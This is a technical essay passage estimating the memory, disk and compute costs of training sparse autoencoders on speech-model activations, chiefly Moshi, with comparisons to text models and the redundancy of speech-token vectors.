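Few researchers have worked at these lengths even with text. Rosser and colleagues note that many recent studies leave contexts of more than 100 tokens, or eight seconds in Moshi, to future work. Their method keeps only the blocks of a pattern with the strongest links. On written reasoning of up to 10,000 tokens, it discarded 97 to 99% of the links while the model still produced the same next two tokens. If that held for speech, an hour of unwindowed patterns would shrink from 2 terabytes to about 20 to 60 GB, plus the space needed to record which links remain. But matching two tokens is a lenient test, and in a separate retrieval task, heavier pruning caused failures beyond 8,000 tokens when the information was near the end. Nobody seems to have tried the method on a speech model.

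### Memory, disk and summaries

A researcher doesn't need to keep everything the model computes. Some data must be in memory while the model runs, some must be saved to disk for later, and some can be reduced to a few numbers immediately.

Memory limits how a researcher can run the model. The 7 billion parameters of Moshi's backbone take 14 GB in 16-bit numbers. The model also holds keys and values, the vectors that its attention heads compare and copy, for each position in its window. If every head has its own, these take another 1.6 GB for 3,000 positions, and would take 24 GB for an hour without a window. The full attention patterns don't have to be in memory, because FlashAttention, which Défossez and colleagues used to train Helium, works through each pattern in small blocks. A researcher who wants complete patterns loses this memory saving. For one layer over an unwindowed hour, the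 32 full patterns would need 130 GB, more than an 80 GB graphics processor (GPU) can hold.

Recorded activation vectors occupy memory only until software writes them to disk. During a live conversation, all 32 layers produce 3.3 megabytes a second, which an ordinary disk can easily write. The model can process saved recordings faster than real time. In *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, Kuzmin, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured Moshi at 17 times real time on one GPU. At that speed, the layers would produce about 56 megabytes a second.

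Goodfire had to store a faster stream. Its machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 text tokens a second, which produced about 200 megabytes a second for a single layer before compression. Waiting for each transfer would have slowed the model down, so the company's software first copies the vectors to a reserved area of GPU memory. While the model keeps running, one process moves them to main memory and another compresses them and writes them to disk. The software also labels each vector with its source and its place in the sequence, because it mixes several inputs in one batch and splits long ones into chunks. For speech, that label links each vector to a moment in the recording.

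Saving vectors to disk makes sense when a researcher will read them repeatedly. Riera and colleagues passed over their training conversations 200 times when training probes to predict changes of speaker, so rerunning Moshi for every pass would have been wasteful. The alternative is to save the 1.1 megabytes of codes and rerun the model when needed. The saved codes and text must include Moshi's own side, because Moshi picks its words partly at random and would otherwise produce a different conversation. The software behind *Llama Scope* regenerates vectors, holding them in a temporary buffer that it refills as training uses them up. Whether regenerating vectors is more efficient than storing them depends on how often training needs the data. Reusing stored vectors during a training run also reduces the disk space needed. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov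 (2026) reused stored text activations and cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64 with little loss of quality.

Some analyses need the vectors only briefly. Riera and colleagues also scored how similarly the vectors from the two copies of Moshi were arranged, shifting one copy's vectors earlier or later in time. The score peaked at about 0.5 with almost no shift and fell to about 0.25 at long shifts. A 100-second conversation produces about 10 megabytes of final-layer vectors per copy, which the software could delete after computing one score for each shift.

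Averaging over layers also reduces storage. Kuzmin and colleagues tested whether a classifier could recognise a speaker from Moshi's activations, using layers 1, 16 and 32 and an average over all 32. Its error rate was 6.4% with the average and between 5.6% and 7.3% with the single layers, compared with 50% for guessing. Saving only the average would shrink the hour from 11.8 GB to 0.37 GB, with little apparent loss for this purpose. In a version of SALM-Duplex, another full-duplex model, speakers became harder to recognise in deeper layers, with the error rate rising from 7.5% in the first layer to 20.1% in the last. The average gave an error rate of 11.2%, and a researcher who had saved only averages couldn't have recovered the difference between layers.

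The low error rates mean that deleting the sound files doesn't make a collection of stored activations anonymous, because the vectors still identify the speakers. Kuzmin and colleagues regard this as a compliance risk under European data protection law.

A researcher who already has a trained autoencoder can save its active features instead of the activation vectors. With 50 active features per position, and four bytes to store each feature's number and strength together, one layer takes 9 megabytes an hour instead of 369. This method loses whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and it doesn't reduce the storage needed to train the autoencoder.

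### An hour in which nobody speaks

If Moshi runs for an hour in an empty room and never says a word, it still produces 45,000 positions and 11.8 GB of activations, because the formula doesn't depend on whether anyone speaks. The transcript is empty, so the ratio of audio to text storage is undefined. A half-duplex model that receives sound only when a detector picks up speech would produce no activations in that hour.

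Défossez and colleagues note that the codes Moshi generates when quiet have no fixed value. These codes and the room's background noise can change from frame to frame, and the activation vectors change with them, so a silent stretch can't be stored as one vector and a count of repetitions.

Text researchers skip padding tokens when they collect activations, as Lieberum and colleagues did. Moshi's text stream fills with padding whenever the user is talking, so skipping padding there would discard most of the activations the model computed while listening.

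Those positions contain usable information. Riera and colleagues trained some of their probes on the listening copy of Moshi to predict when the other copy would stop talking. The probes did better than chance, although the researchers consider the results optimistic because all the conversations were short and began from the same prompt.

Ordinary conversation is partly silent. The Hindi recordings of Singh and colleagues had 19 silent seconds a minute, and at that rate silence would account for 3.7 of the 11.8 GB of activations for an hour of audio.

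## What it costs to train a sparse autoencoder on audio activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained on hundreds of millions of activation vectors. To produce them, a researcher must run the speech model over a large collection of recordings, then either save the vectors to disk or feed them straight into training. Training the SAE takes additional computing time.

The number of arithmetic operations for harvesting depends mainly on the size of the speech model. A transformer uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per position:

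harvesting operations per position = 2 × model parameters

Moshi's backbone needs 14 billion operations per position. Attention to earlier positions adds about 11% once its window of 3,000 steps is full. For models that use only some of their parameters at each position, only those parameters count. Qwen3-Omni's backbone has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion at each position, so it needs less than half as many operations per position as Moshi's.

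The cost of training the SAE depends on the vector width and on the number of features in the dictionary. The encoder and decoder matrices each have width × dictionary size entries, so passing one vector through both takes 4 × width × dictionary size operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each entry and takes about twice as many operations again:

training operations per vector = 12 × width × dictionary size

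With Moshi's width of 4,096 and a dictionary of 65,536 features, this comes to 3.2 billion.

Timings from Lieberum and colleagues fit the second formula. They trained an SAE with 131,072 features on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, and each step of 4,096 vectors took 45 milliseconds, which they put at 50.8% of the chips' top speed. If the vectors came from Gemma 2 9B, the formula gives 2.3 × 10^13 operations per step. To finish a step in 45 milliseconds, eight chips rated at 123 trillion operations a second each would have to run at 52% of their top speed.

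### One billion vectors

Collecting one billion vectors per layer from Moshi takes about 22,000 hours of conversation, at 12.5 positions a second. A billion vectors from a text model of the same size would take just as much compute to collect and train on, but would cover far more conversation.

Converting operations into hours requires knowing the speed a GPU reaches in practice. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by Goodfire researcher chanind-goodfire, reports timings for SAE training on NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU. One step with 4,096 vectors of width 2,304 and a dictionary of 262,144 features took 0.127 seconds with 16-bit weights. By the formula, that is about 230 trillion operations a second. The table's totals are calculated from the formulas, not measured, and assume that harvesting runs at the same speed.

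| | One layer | All 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Harvesting, operations | 1.4 × 10^19 | 1.4 × 10^19 |
| Harvesting, H100 hours | 17 | 17 |
| SAE training, operations | 3.2 × 10^18 | 1.0 × 10^20 |
| SAE training, H100 hours | 4 | 125 |
| Storage at 16 bits per number | 8.2 TB | 262 TB |

Harvesting takes the same compute in both columns because one run of the model produces the vectors for every layer. For a single layer, harvesting accounts for about four-fifths of the total compute. With five or more layers, SAE training takes more compute than harvesting. Training also takes more compute with a larger dictionary, and at about 285,000 features, training a single layer's SAE would take as much as harvesting.

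Small SAEs take little compute compared with the models they explain. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 4,096 features on the backbone of IndexTTS2, a speech synthesiser whose activation vectors have 1,280 numbers. Training took 30,000 steps on one H100, and they report that extracting the activations used most of the compute. This is consistent with the formulas, by which even a backbone of 31 million parameters would take as many operations per vector as that SAE.

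The 17 hours in the table are a best case, because they assume that the researcher feeds the model finished recordings, which lets the GPU process many positions at once. A model that generates new speech has to process positions one at a time, and the GPU then spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory. At the speed Kuzmin and colleagues measured for Moshi, 17 times real time on one GPU, collecting the activations would take about 1,300 GPU-hours. Running many conversations at once on the same GPU should reduce that figure.

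Du and colleagues wanted vectors from speech the model was generating, so they had to use the slower method of generating it. They had the model read 400 sentences in seven emotions and 20 voices, 56,000 utterances in all, and kept only the vectors from the generated positions. Finding the features for each emotion then took another 43,408 utterances. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* instead fed existing recordings through CosyVoice3 to find the moments when each feature was most active.

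### Storing vectors or computing them again

For Gemma Scope, the 2024 collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 text models, Lieberum and colleagues saved a total of about 20 pebibytes (22,500 terabytes) of activations. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at least ten times less than regenerating them once.

They also reused the same vectors to train several SAEs for each site with different numbers of active features, more than 2,000 SAEs in total, and they wanted to be able to retrain any of them at any time. They write that regenerating the vectors would have been better if disk space had been strictly limited, if the disks had been too slow, or if they had known all the training settings in advance. In the last case, one run of the model could have supplied every SAE at once.

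Slow disks are an obstacle because an SAE is shallow and processes its data quickly. Each training step reads 4,096 vectors from Gemma 2 9B, which take up 59 megabytes at 32 bits per number. At 45 milliseconds a step, the disks have to deliver 1.3 gigabytes a second, consistent with the rate of over 1 GiB a second that Lieberum and colleagues report. Training several SAEs separately on the same site would multiply this rate, so the researchers used servers that read each batch once and sent it to all the SAEs.

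One H100 could train a 65,536-feature SAE for Moshi on about 71,000 vectors a second, or 0.6 gigabytes a second at 16 bits per number. An H100 running Moshi would produce vectors for at most about 16,000 positions a second. Without stored vectors, four or five H100s would have to run Moshi to keep one H100 busy with training.

A researcher who wants to try ten settings for one layer has three options:

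| Method | H100 hours | Disk space |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest once and store the vectors | 56 | 8.2 TB |
| Harvest again for every setting | about 210 | almost none |
| Harvest once and train all ten SAEs together | 56 | almost none |

The last option looks best, but it needs a lot of GPU memory. An SAE of this size has 537 million parameters. Training stores four 32-bit numbers for each parameter: its value, its gradient, and two running averages used by Adam, the standard training algorithm. That takes 8.6 GB per SAE and 86 GB for all ten, slightly more than one 80 GB GPU holds. Training one SAE for each of the 32 layers at the same time would take 275 GB. The researcher also has to choose all ten settings before seeing any results.

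Doubling the number of positions doubles both the disk space and the work of regenerating the vectors, so speech's position rate doesn't affect the choice between storing and regenerating them. How the model produces the vectors matters more. If it has to generate speech step by step, as in the study by Du and colleagues, regeneration takes much more compute and storage becomes more attractive.

The vectors need to be shuffled before training, whether they come from disk or directly from the model. Neighbouring vectors from one recording resemble each other, so a batch made up of them would bias the SAE toward that recording. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled their vectors in groups of about a million and suspected that more thorough shuffling would help little. At Moshi's rate, a million vectors cover 22 hours of conversation.

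### Autoencoders that span several layers

Gemma Scope 2 (McDougall et al., 2025), which covers the Gemma 3 models, kept most of this method. It used the same arrangement of chips for single-layer SAEs, the same division of work among the chips, the same shuffling and the same batch size, but about five times as much data. Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability Team reported in December 2025 that the project had stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total.

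The new collection also contains models that cover several layers, because a network can spread one property over several layers, and separate SAEs would each capture only part of it. A crosscoder uses a single dictionary to reconstruct the activations of several layers. A cross-layer transcoder uses the inputs to the layers' MLPs to predict the MLPs' outputs. In both, each feature reads from one layer and contributes to that layer and later ones.

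A cross-layer transcoder needs a separate decoder direction for each feature at every layer the feature contributes to, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. Each feature reads from one layer and contributes to that layer and every later one, which gives 528 pairs of layers in Moshi, which has 32 layers. With 65,536 features per layer, the transcoder would have about 150 billion parameters, compared with 17 billion for 32 separate SAEs. Its weights alone would take about 300 gigabytes at 16 bits.

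The number of operations would also grow with the square of the number of layers, but McDougall and colleagues' software skips multiplications by zero. Because only a few features are active for any one input, the operations then grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. Skipping these multiplications could also reduce the compute needed to train single-layer SAEs. If the software skips every inactive feature in the decoder and in the backward pass, the main computation left is the encoder's forward pass, which accounts for 2 of the 12 operations in the formula.

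Skipping operations doesn't reduce the number of parameters in memory, so the researchers split the decoder across many chips. They also started from trained single-layer SAEs, which train faster, and removed features that duplicated a feature from an earlier layer. Even so, they limited the crosscoders to four layers per model and trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

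### Lower numerical precision

Storing numbers in fewer bits saves memory, but the savings depend on which numbers a researcher shortens. The tests by chanind-goodfire covered the SAE's weights, the matrix multiplications during training, and the running averages that Adam keeps. They didn't cover activations on disk, because the language model ran at 16 bits and its vectors went straight into training. The savings therefore apply to GPU memory and speed, not to the storage totals above.

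Most of the tests used SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on 500 million tokens from one layer of a small text model, Gemma-2-2b or Qwen2.5-3B. Reducing the weights to 16 bits made no measurable difference, and neither did multiplying in 8 bits. Reducing Adam's running averages to 8 bits also looked harmless. Scores on a benchmark of 113 classification tasks fell by less than they vary between repeated runs.

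The damage appeared on rare inputs. Activations at the first position of a text are 14 times the normal size in Gemma and 55 times in Qwen. The researcher had left such positions out of training and used them as a test. With 8-bit averages, the Gemma SAE's error on them was 23 times as large as at full precision. Stochastic rounding, which rounds each number up or down at random so that small changes aren't always lost, reduced the error to about twice that at full precision, and each step took 1.6% longer.

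Speech backbones that started as text models may have the same outsized activations at the first position. That position is 0.1% of a 1,024-token text but 4% of a two-second clip in Moshi, so checking for the effect matters more when training on short clips. Nobody seems to have tested these settings on a speech model.

8-bit averages also cause a problem for SAEs that learn a threshold for each feature, the type used in both Gemma Scope collections. With otherwise identical settings, one such SAE had 17 active features per vector with full-precision averages and 70 with 8-bit averages. Keeping the averages for the thresholds at full precision largely restored the original behaviour, although only one shorter run supports this.

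With 262,144 features, 16-bit weights and 8-bit averages reduced memory from 50 to 22 GiB and made each step 1.4 times as fast. Recomputing some intermediate results instead of storing them cut memory by another half but made steps 30 to 40% slower. With both methods, an SAE with just over a million features trained on a single H100 alongside the language model, though the test lasted only 200 steps. Using 16-bit weights and adjustments with 8-bit averages for the 32 Moshi SAEs would cut the 275 GB to about 103 GB, which fits on two 80 GB GPUs with some room for the rest of the training data.

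### A rolling buffer instead of a full store

Aparin and colleagues at Huawei trained SAEs on the speech encoders of HuBERT and Whisper, in several sizes, without storing the full set of activations. They used eight V100s, an older NVIDIA GPU. Most of their analysis concerns HuBERT-base and Whisper-small, which both have 12 layers and activation vectors of 768 numbers.

The researchers trained each SAE for 200,000 steps on batches of 2,500 vectors, or 500 million vectors in all. At 50 vectors a second, that is just under 2,800 hours of audio. About 40% of the vectors came from speech, 45% from music and 15% from other sounds, because the researchers gave extra weight to several small collections of noises, laughter and other non-speech audio.

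Aparin and colleagues trained their SAEs from a rolling buffer of 100 batches, which avoided storing all 500 million vectors. Their software drew recordings at random, ran them through the encoder and added the resulting vectors to the buffer, from which the SAEs took random batches. The buffer held 250,000 vectors, or about 83 minutes of audio. At 32 bits per number, it would take 0.8 gigabytes per layer, while storing every vector would have taken about 1.5 terabytes per layer, or 18 terabytes for all 12. The SAEs for all layers trained in parallel on the same recordings, so one pass through the encoder produced the vectors for all 12.

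Streaming suits small encoders. The 12 layers contain roughly 85 million parameters, so running them over all 2,800 hours takes about 8.5 × 10^16 operations, or six minutes at the H100 speed used above. Collecting the activations again for a new setting is therefore quick, but with Moshi it would take 17 hours for a billion vectors. Streaming also let the researchers mix noise or music into a random selection of recordings as they went, whereas a stored set would have fixed one version of each recording.

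Aparin and colleagues compared dictionaries of 8 and 32 times the vector width, each with five limits on the number of active features. The larger dictionary takes four times as many operations to train, but it reconstructed the activations hardly any better, and for HuBERT it did slightly worse when few features were active. They chose the smaller one, which has 6,144 features, with 50 active per vector.

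They also tried EnCodec, an audio codec, but dropped it because the SAE used only about as many features as the codec's vectors have dimensions. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers five codecs, including EnCodec and Moshi's codec, Mimi. Its recipe gives a dictionary of 5,120 features for Mimi's 512-dimensional vectors. Training this SAE takes 31 million operations per vector, about 1% of what the Moshi backbone SAE takes. The study made 300 passes over its data, so storing the vectors clearly makes sense.

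### How much data is enough

A shorter training run would save on both harvesting and training. Aparin and colleagues saved a copy of each SAE after 100,000 steps, about 1,400 hours of audio, and compared its features with those of the final SAE. They counted two features as matching if both were active at more than half of the positions where either was.

On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, most features in the last layer had a match halfway through training: 4,340 of 6,144 for HuBERT (71%) and 4,650 for Whisper (76%). Only 3,164 features (51%) matched between two HuBERT SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting values. The second half of training thus changed fewer features than a different random start did.

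The early layers had settled much less. In layer 1, only 25% of HuBERT's features and 21% of Whisper's matched between the halfway point and the end. The match rate also varied with the kind of sound. On a collection of everyday sounds, 48% of HuBERT's layer 12 features and 42% of Whisper's matched, although some features may have lacked a match only because they were never active on the test recordings.

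These comparisons can't show that half the data is enough. The halfway copy and the finished SAE share the same starting values, so they should match better than two separate runs would, regardless of how much data they were trained on. The training schedule also shrinks the updates over the last fifth of the run, so a run planned for 100,000 steps would end with different weights from the halfway copy. And a feature can become more or less useful while still matching its counterpart. Still, the results make a shorter run a reasonable first attempt for speech in late layers and a poor one for early layers.

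Text offers a more direct test of whether more data helps. chanind-goodfire trained SAEs on 114 to 909 million tokens, with dictionaries of 32,768 to 524,288 features. The SAEs' classification scores all fell between 0.775 and 0.792, where 0.5 is guessing. The benchmark couldn't reliably detect differences that small, so eight times as much data brought no detectable gain. Errors on the excluded first positions tended to grow with more data and larger dictionaries, from 8 to more than 2,000 times the error on ordinary tokens.

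Lieberum and colleagues trained Gemma Scope's larger dictionaries on more data, from 4 billion tokens for 16,384 features to 16 billion for about a million. The largest dictionaries had roughly 15,000 vectors per feature, the same ratio as a billion vectors for Moshi's 65,536 features. Aparin and colleagues had about 81,000 vectors per feature, so their SAEs had enough data by that standard, even at the halfway point. The CosyVoice3 SAEs, trained on about 250 million tokens, had about the same ratio as Gemma Scope's largest dictionaries.

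### What a university group can afford

University groups have already trained SAEs on audio models. Du and colleagues did so at William & Mary, and Singh and colleagues at Dartmouth and MIT trained theirs on the music generator MusicGen. The MusicGen team used one machine with four L40S GPUs. Their dataset had about 160,000 clips, most around ten seconds long, which gives about 80 million vectors per layer at 50 positions a second. They trained 40 SAEs, covering five layers in each of two model sizes, with two dictionary sizes and two limits on active features.

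The table compares these budgets with the Moshi example and one Gemma Scope SAE. The last two columns come from the training formula and the speed of 230 trillion operations a second. Small SAEs would run more slowly than that because they don't keep a large GPU fully busy.

| SAE | Vectors | Width | Features | Training operations | H100 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aparin and colleagues, Whisper or HuBERT | 500 million | 768 | 6,144 | 2.8 × 10^16 | 2 minutes |
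| Singh and colleagues, larger MusicGen, one pass | 80 million | 2,048 | 65,536 | 1.3 × 10^17 | 9 minutes |
| Example for one layer of Moshi | 1 billion | 4,096 | 65,536 | 3.2 × 10^18 | 4 hours |
| Lieberum and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | 8 billion | 3,584 | 131,072 | 4.5 × 10^19 | 54 hours |

Actual projects take longer than the formula suggests because they also involve loading data, processing recordings and repeating failed runs. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that training one language-model SAE took about 24 hours on a single A100, the GPU generation before the H100. *Evaluating Neural Data Tokenizers* (2026), a study of models for brain recordings, reports about 9,500 GPU-hours for the experiments in the paper and roughly 5,000 more for exploratory training runs. The group had its own GPUs and also rented eight H100s for about three weeks.

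By these standards, training an SAE for one layer of Moshi is easily feasible. Harvesting and training take about 21 H100 hours, and the activations fill 8.2 terabytes of disk space. All 32 layers would take about 140 hours, which is still modest, but they would need 262 terabytes of storage, more than many groups have. Those groups could stream the vectors instead of storing them, and train all the SAEs together in the memory of several GPUs. If the model has to generate the speech itself, harvesting would take 1,300 hours and become the largest part of the compute.

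A collection on the scale of Gemma Scope takes much more compute to train. Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, and Google DeepMind (2024) put the figure at about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. If GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations, Gemma Scope's compute would equal at least 75,000 H100 hours, about eight times the compute for the brain-recording study's reported experiments. Training such a collection for Moshi, with 8 billion vectors from each of three sites in every layer, would also require about 178,000 hours of audio and 6.3 petabytes of storage.

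Du and colleagues worked at a much smaller scale, but still cite computing and storage requirements as the reason they ran their full analysis on only one backbone. Aparin and colleagues, with eight GPUs, say computational constraints kept them from studying larger encoders in detail.

Usable features don't increase in proportion to dictionary size. Singh and colleagues kept only features that were active in 1 to 25% of their test clips. In the larger MusicGen model, with up to 100 active features per vector, the small dictionaries produced 716 usable features across the five layers, and the large ones produced 3,286. Training the large dictionaries took eight times as many operations for 4.6 times as many usable features, and 99% of their entries failed the filter.

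Someone also has to listen to audio clips to find out what the features represent. Singh and colleagues estimated that if 1% of a dictionary of 65,536 features were active, playing ten ten-second clips for each active feature would take about 18 hours for a single SAE, not including the time needed to interpret them. They instead used a multimodal model and a set of audio classifiers to propose labels, and asked 80 people to check a sample.

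## Whether the comparison with text should count tokens, hours or content

The figures so far suggest a simple argument for why speech costs more to interpret than text:

1. A minute of speech takes up more positions in a model than its transcript does.
2. Storage and compute grow with the number of positions.
3. Finding the same features takes the same amount of talk, whether it reaches the model as sound or as text.

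If these claims all hold, storage and compute are multiplied by the ratio of positions to text tokens, which is about 3.8 for Moshi and 15 for Llama-Mimi. Current models mostly support the claims about positions and the storage and compute they require. The claim about the amount of talk is much less certain and could be wrong in either direction.

### The number of positions is a design choice

Speech takes up more positions than text in Moshi and similar models, but it doesn't have to. *TASLA* (Hsu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) aligns speech tokens with the text, which gives about 2.62 tokens a second. A backbone with one position for each of these tokens would need no more positions than a text model. This rate is also a check on the 3.25 text tokens a second assumed so far. Using 2.62 instead would raise Moshi's ratio of speech positions to text tokens from 3.8 to 4.8.

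Such low rates can lose acoustic detail, the problem Hsu and colleagues set out to fix. A tokenizer can also keep its rate low if the decoder gets some of the information separately. The tokenizer in *TaDiCodec* (2025) uses 6.25 tokens and 87.5 bits per second of speech, while Mimi's eight codebooks use 1,100 bits. TaDiCodec's decoder also receives the text and a prompt, so the tokens don't have to carry everything in the recording. A low token rate therefore doesn't prove that speech contains little information.

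### Equal numbers of vectors cost the same

Training an SAE on a billion vectors takes the same compute whether they come from Moshi or from a text model of the same size, because the formula doesn't depend on their source, but the two sets of vectors cover different amounts of speech.

The table shows this for one layer of a model with Moshi's dimensions and an SAE with 65,536 features. The totals are calculated, not measured, and assume continuous speech at 150 words a minute.

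| Input | Positions per second | Talk covered by one billion vectors | Vectors from 22,000 hours of talk | H100 hours to harvest and train | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text transcript | 3.25 | 85,000 hours | 0.26 billion | 5 | 2.1 TB |
| Speech, four 25 Hz frames per position | 6.25 | 44,000 hours | 0.5 billion | 10 | 4.1 TB |
| Speech, as in Moshi | 12.5 | 22,000 hours | 1 billion | 21 | 8.2 TB |
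| Speech, four codebooks flattened | 50 | 5,600 hours | 4 billion | 83 | 33 TB |
| Speech, eight codebooks flattened | 100 | 2,800 hours | 8 billion | 166 | 66 TB |

The last three columns apply to a researcher who wants to cover a fixed amount of speech. The third column applies to a researcher with a fixed budget, who gets less speech as the position rate rises. Even the 22,000 hours for Moshi are a small sample of its pre-training data, which Ohashi and colleagues put at 7 million hours, about 300 times as much.

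Datasets with similar amounts of audio can differ in size when measured in vectors. Aparin and colleagues trained each SAE on twice as many vectors as the CosyVoice3 study used, but their encoders also produce twice as many per second, so both datasets cover roughly 2,800 hours. The CosyVoice3 dataset covers somewhat fewer hours because some of its positions hold text.

The memory an SAE needs depends on its width and dictionary size, and the work of naming features depends on how many there are, so neither grows with the number of positions. Naming may still be harder for audio features than for text features. In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, a language model wrote a label for each feature and then tried to pick out new examples using the label. The labels scored 0.92 for text features and 0.65 for audio features, where guessing would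 score 0.5.

### One word in a billion vectors

Suppose a word occurs once in every million spoken words, or about once in 111 hours of continuous talk. A billion vectors from transcripts would include the word about 770 times, at 1.3 vectors each. A billion from Moshi would include it 200 times, at five vectors each, and a billion from a model with 50 positions a second would include it 50 times, at 20 vectors each. In all three cases, the SAE gets about 1,000 vectors for the word.

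If every vector were a new example of the word, the three SAEs would have equally good data on it. A speech SAE would then need less talk than a text SAE to find the same feature, contrary to the claim that both need the same amount.

If the vectors from one utterance were copies of each other, the SAE would need as many utterances from speech as from text, but the researcher could delete the copies before training. Here too, training the SAE on speech would not have to take 3.8 times as much compute as training it on text. Harvesting the vectors still would, because the model has to process every position to compute the later ones.

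A thought experiment shows what happens with exact copies. Imagine a version of Moshi that receives every frame twice, and suppose that both copies produce the same vector. The position rate doubles to 25 a second, the ratio to text rises from 3.8 to 7.7, and an hour of activations takes twice the space. The average reconstruction loss, however, doesn't change:

(1/2N) Σ 2‖x − x̂‖² = (1/N) Σ ‖x − x̂‖²

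N is the number of vectors before the doubling. The same SAE minimises both sides, so a researcher can delete every second vector without losing anything. If all the vectors are kept, a billion of them cover only 11,000 hours of audio.

In a real transformer the copies would differ slightly, because the second can attend to the first. The model would also have to predict a repeat after the first copy and a new frame after the second. An SAE might use a few features to tell the copies apart, and those features wouldn't help anyone studying speech.

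### How much neighbouring vectors repeat

Most of the evidence on real speech models comes from researchers trying to make them faster. They merge or delete positions and check whether the model still works.

Xiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Distinct Representations for Every Speech Token?*, tested two models that take speech as input, Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio. They marked the word boundaries, averaged the vectors within each word at a single layer, and passed the shorter sequence to the later layers. Kimi-Audio has 12.5 positions a second, and keeping one vector per word left 26% of them, so a word took up about four positions. Merging at layer 25 of 28 raised the share of words the model transcribed wrongly only from 1.3% to 1.5%. Merging at the input raised it to 54%.

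They also tried merging vectors by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction and is 1 when the directions are identical. At layer 30 of Qwen2-Audio's 32 layers, each vector joined the current group if its similarity to any of the group's last three vectors was at least 0.6. This left 5% of the positions, or 1.3 per second, which is fewer than the number of tokens per second in a transcript. The error rate stayed at about 1.6%.

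This doesn't mean that 95% of the vectors were copies. Few layers remain after layer 30, so the model may already have moved the information needed for its answer to the positions where it generates that answer. A similarity of 0.6 is also a loose standard. If two vectors of equal length are that similar, 64% of the squared length of one is perpendicular to the other, and an SAE would have to reconstruct that part too. With a threshold of 0.8, a third of the positions remained at layer 29 and 79% remained at the input.

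Averaging also worked much better than deleting. At layer 20 of Qwen2-Audio, with 26% of positions left, the error rate was 18% after averaging and 102% after deleting at regular intervals. The rate can exceed 100% because the model sometimes gets stuck repeating words. If the vectors within a word had been copies, deleting most of them would have worked as well as averaging. Vectors in late layers therefore repeat each other far more than vectors at the input or in middle layers, and a researcher studying a middle layer can't assume that most of its vectors are redundant.

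In *TLDR*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) shortened the sequence inside CosyVoice3, the text-to-speech model from the SAE study. They assumed that neighbouring audio codes are largely redundant because sound changes smoothly over short periods. They grouped every four codes into one position, which cut the rate from 25 positions a second to 6.25. They then trained small adapters and left the backbone's weights unchanged. The error rate rose only from 2.02% to 2.03%, and the backbone's memory for keys and values fell by about three-quarters. With eight codes per position, close to the rate of a transcript, the error rate was 2.49%.

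The grouped codes weren't interchangeable, though. When Lee and colleagues combined four codes with a plain average instead of their learned method, the error rate rose to 2.66%. The short sequence held enough information for the words but not for the voice, which also depended on a separate description of the speaker, supplied from outside the backbone to the small network that writes out the codes. Without that description, similarity to the original voice fell from 0.684 to 0.580, while the error rate improved to 1.77%.

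At four codes per position, the SAE study's 250 million vectors could have covered about 11,000 hours instead of 2,800, and the ratio to text would have fallen from 7.7 to 1.9. The speech would have been almost the same. But the adapted backbone might have different features, and nobody seems to have trained an SAE on it.

Redundancy also varies from moment to moment, because consecutive vectors tend to be more alike within a steady sound than where the sound changes. *AudioTETRIS* (Sajid, Vettoruzzo and Vanschoren, 2026) measured the squared distance between consecutive vectors in speech encoders. In the middle layers of three models' encoders, this distance tended to peak where one speech sound gave way to the next, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.68 after smoothing.

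The researchers used these distances and attention weights to choose which positions to keep. Removing 75% of the audio positions in Qwen2-Audio this way raised its transcription error rate from 4.6% to 8.5%, while removing the same share at random raised it to 31.6%. Scores for recognising emotions and answering questions about audio stayed within two points of the original. Gibier, Duroselle and colleagues (2025), in *Segmentwise Pruning in Audio-Language Models*, also kept a quarter of the positions, with relative losses of at most 2% on describing sounds and 4% on answering questions. Transcription seems to depend on brief changes, while a model can pick up emotion from many positions.

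*A Survey of Token Compression for Efficient Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that some silent or noisy tokens carry useful context, so removing even silence may lose information.

Text vectors are redundant too. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (*Priors in Time*, 2025) could explain up to 80% of the variance in a text model's activation vector from the vectors of the preceding 500 tokens. Speech vectors should therefore count for less than text vectors only to the extent that they are more redundant. No published study seems to have compared the two with the same measure, so there is no sound way yet to correct the ratio of 3.8 for redundancy.

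### Autoencoders that use the order of the vectors

Lubana and colleagues show mathematically that a standard SAE, because it ignores the order of the vectors, in effect assumes that the concepts at one position are independent of those at any other. If a speaker's voice is present in a thousand consecutive vectors, the SAE has to detect it separately in each one.

Some newer sparse autoencoders (SAEs) use the order of the tokens. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2026) reserves 20% of the features for content that changes slowly. It adds a term to the training loss that rewards these features for being similarly active on adjacent tokens and penalises similarity between unrelated texts. On Gemma 2 2B, a text model, the resulting SAE explained 75% of the variance in the activations, about the same as two SAEs trained without the term (75% and 76%). Its features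 were better at identifying the subject of a text.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let each feature learn how long to last:

h(t) = λ h(t − 1) + (1 − λ) a(t)

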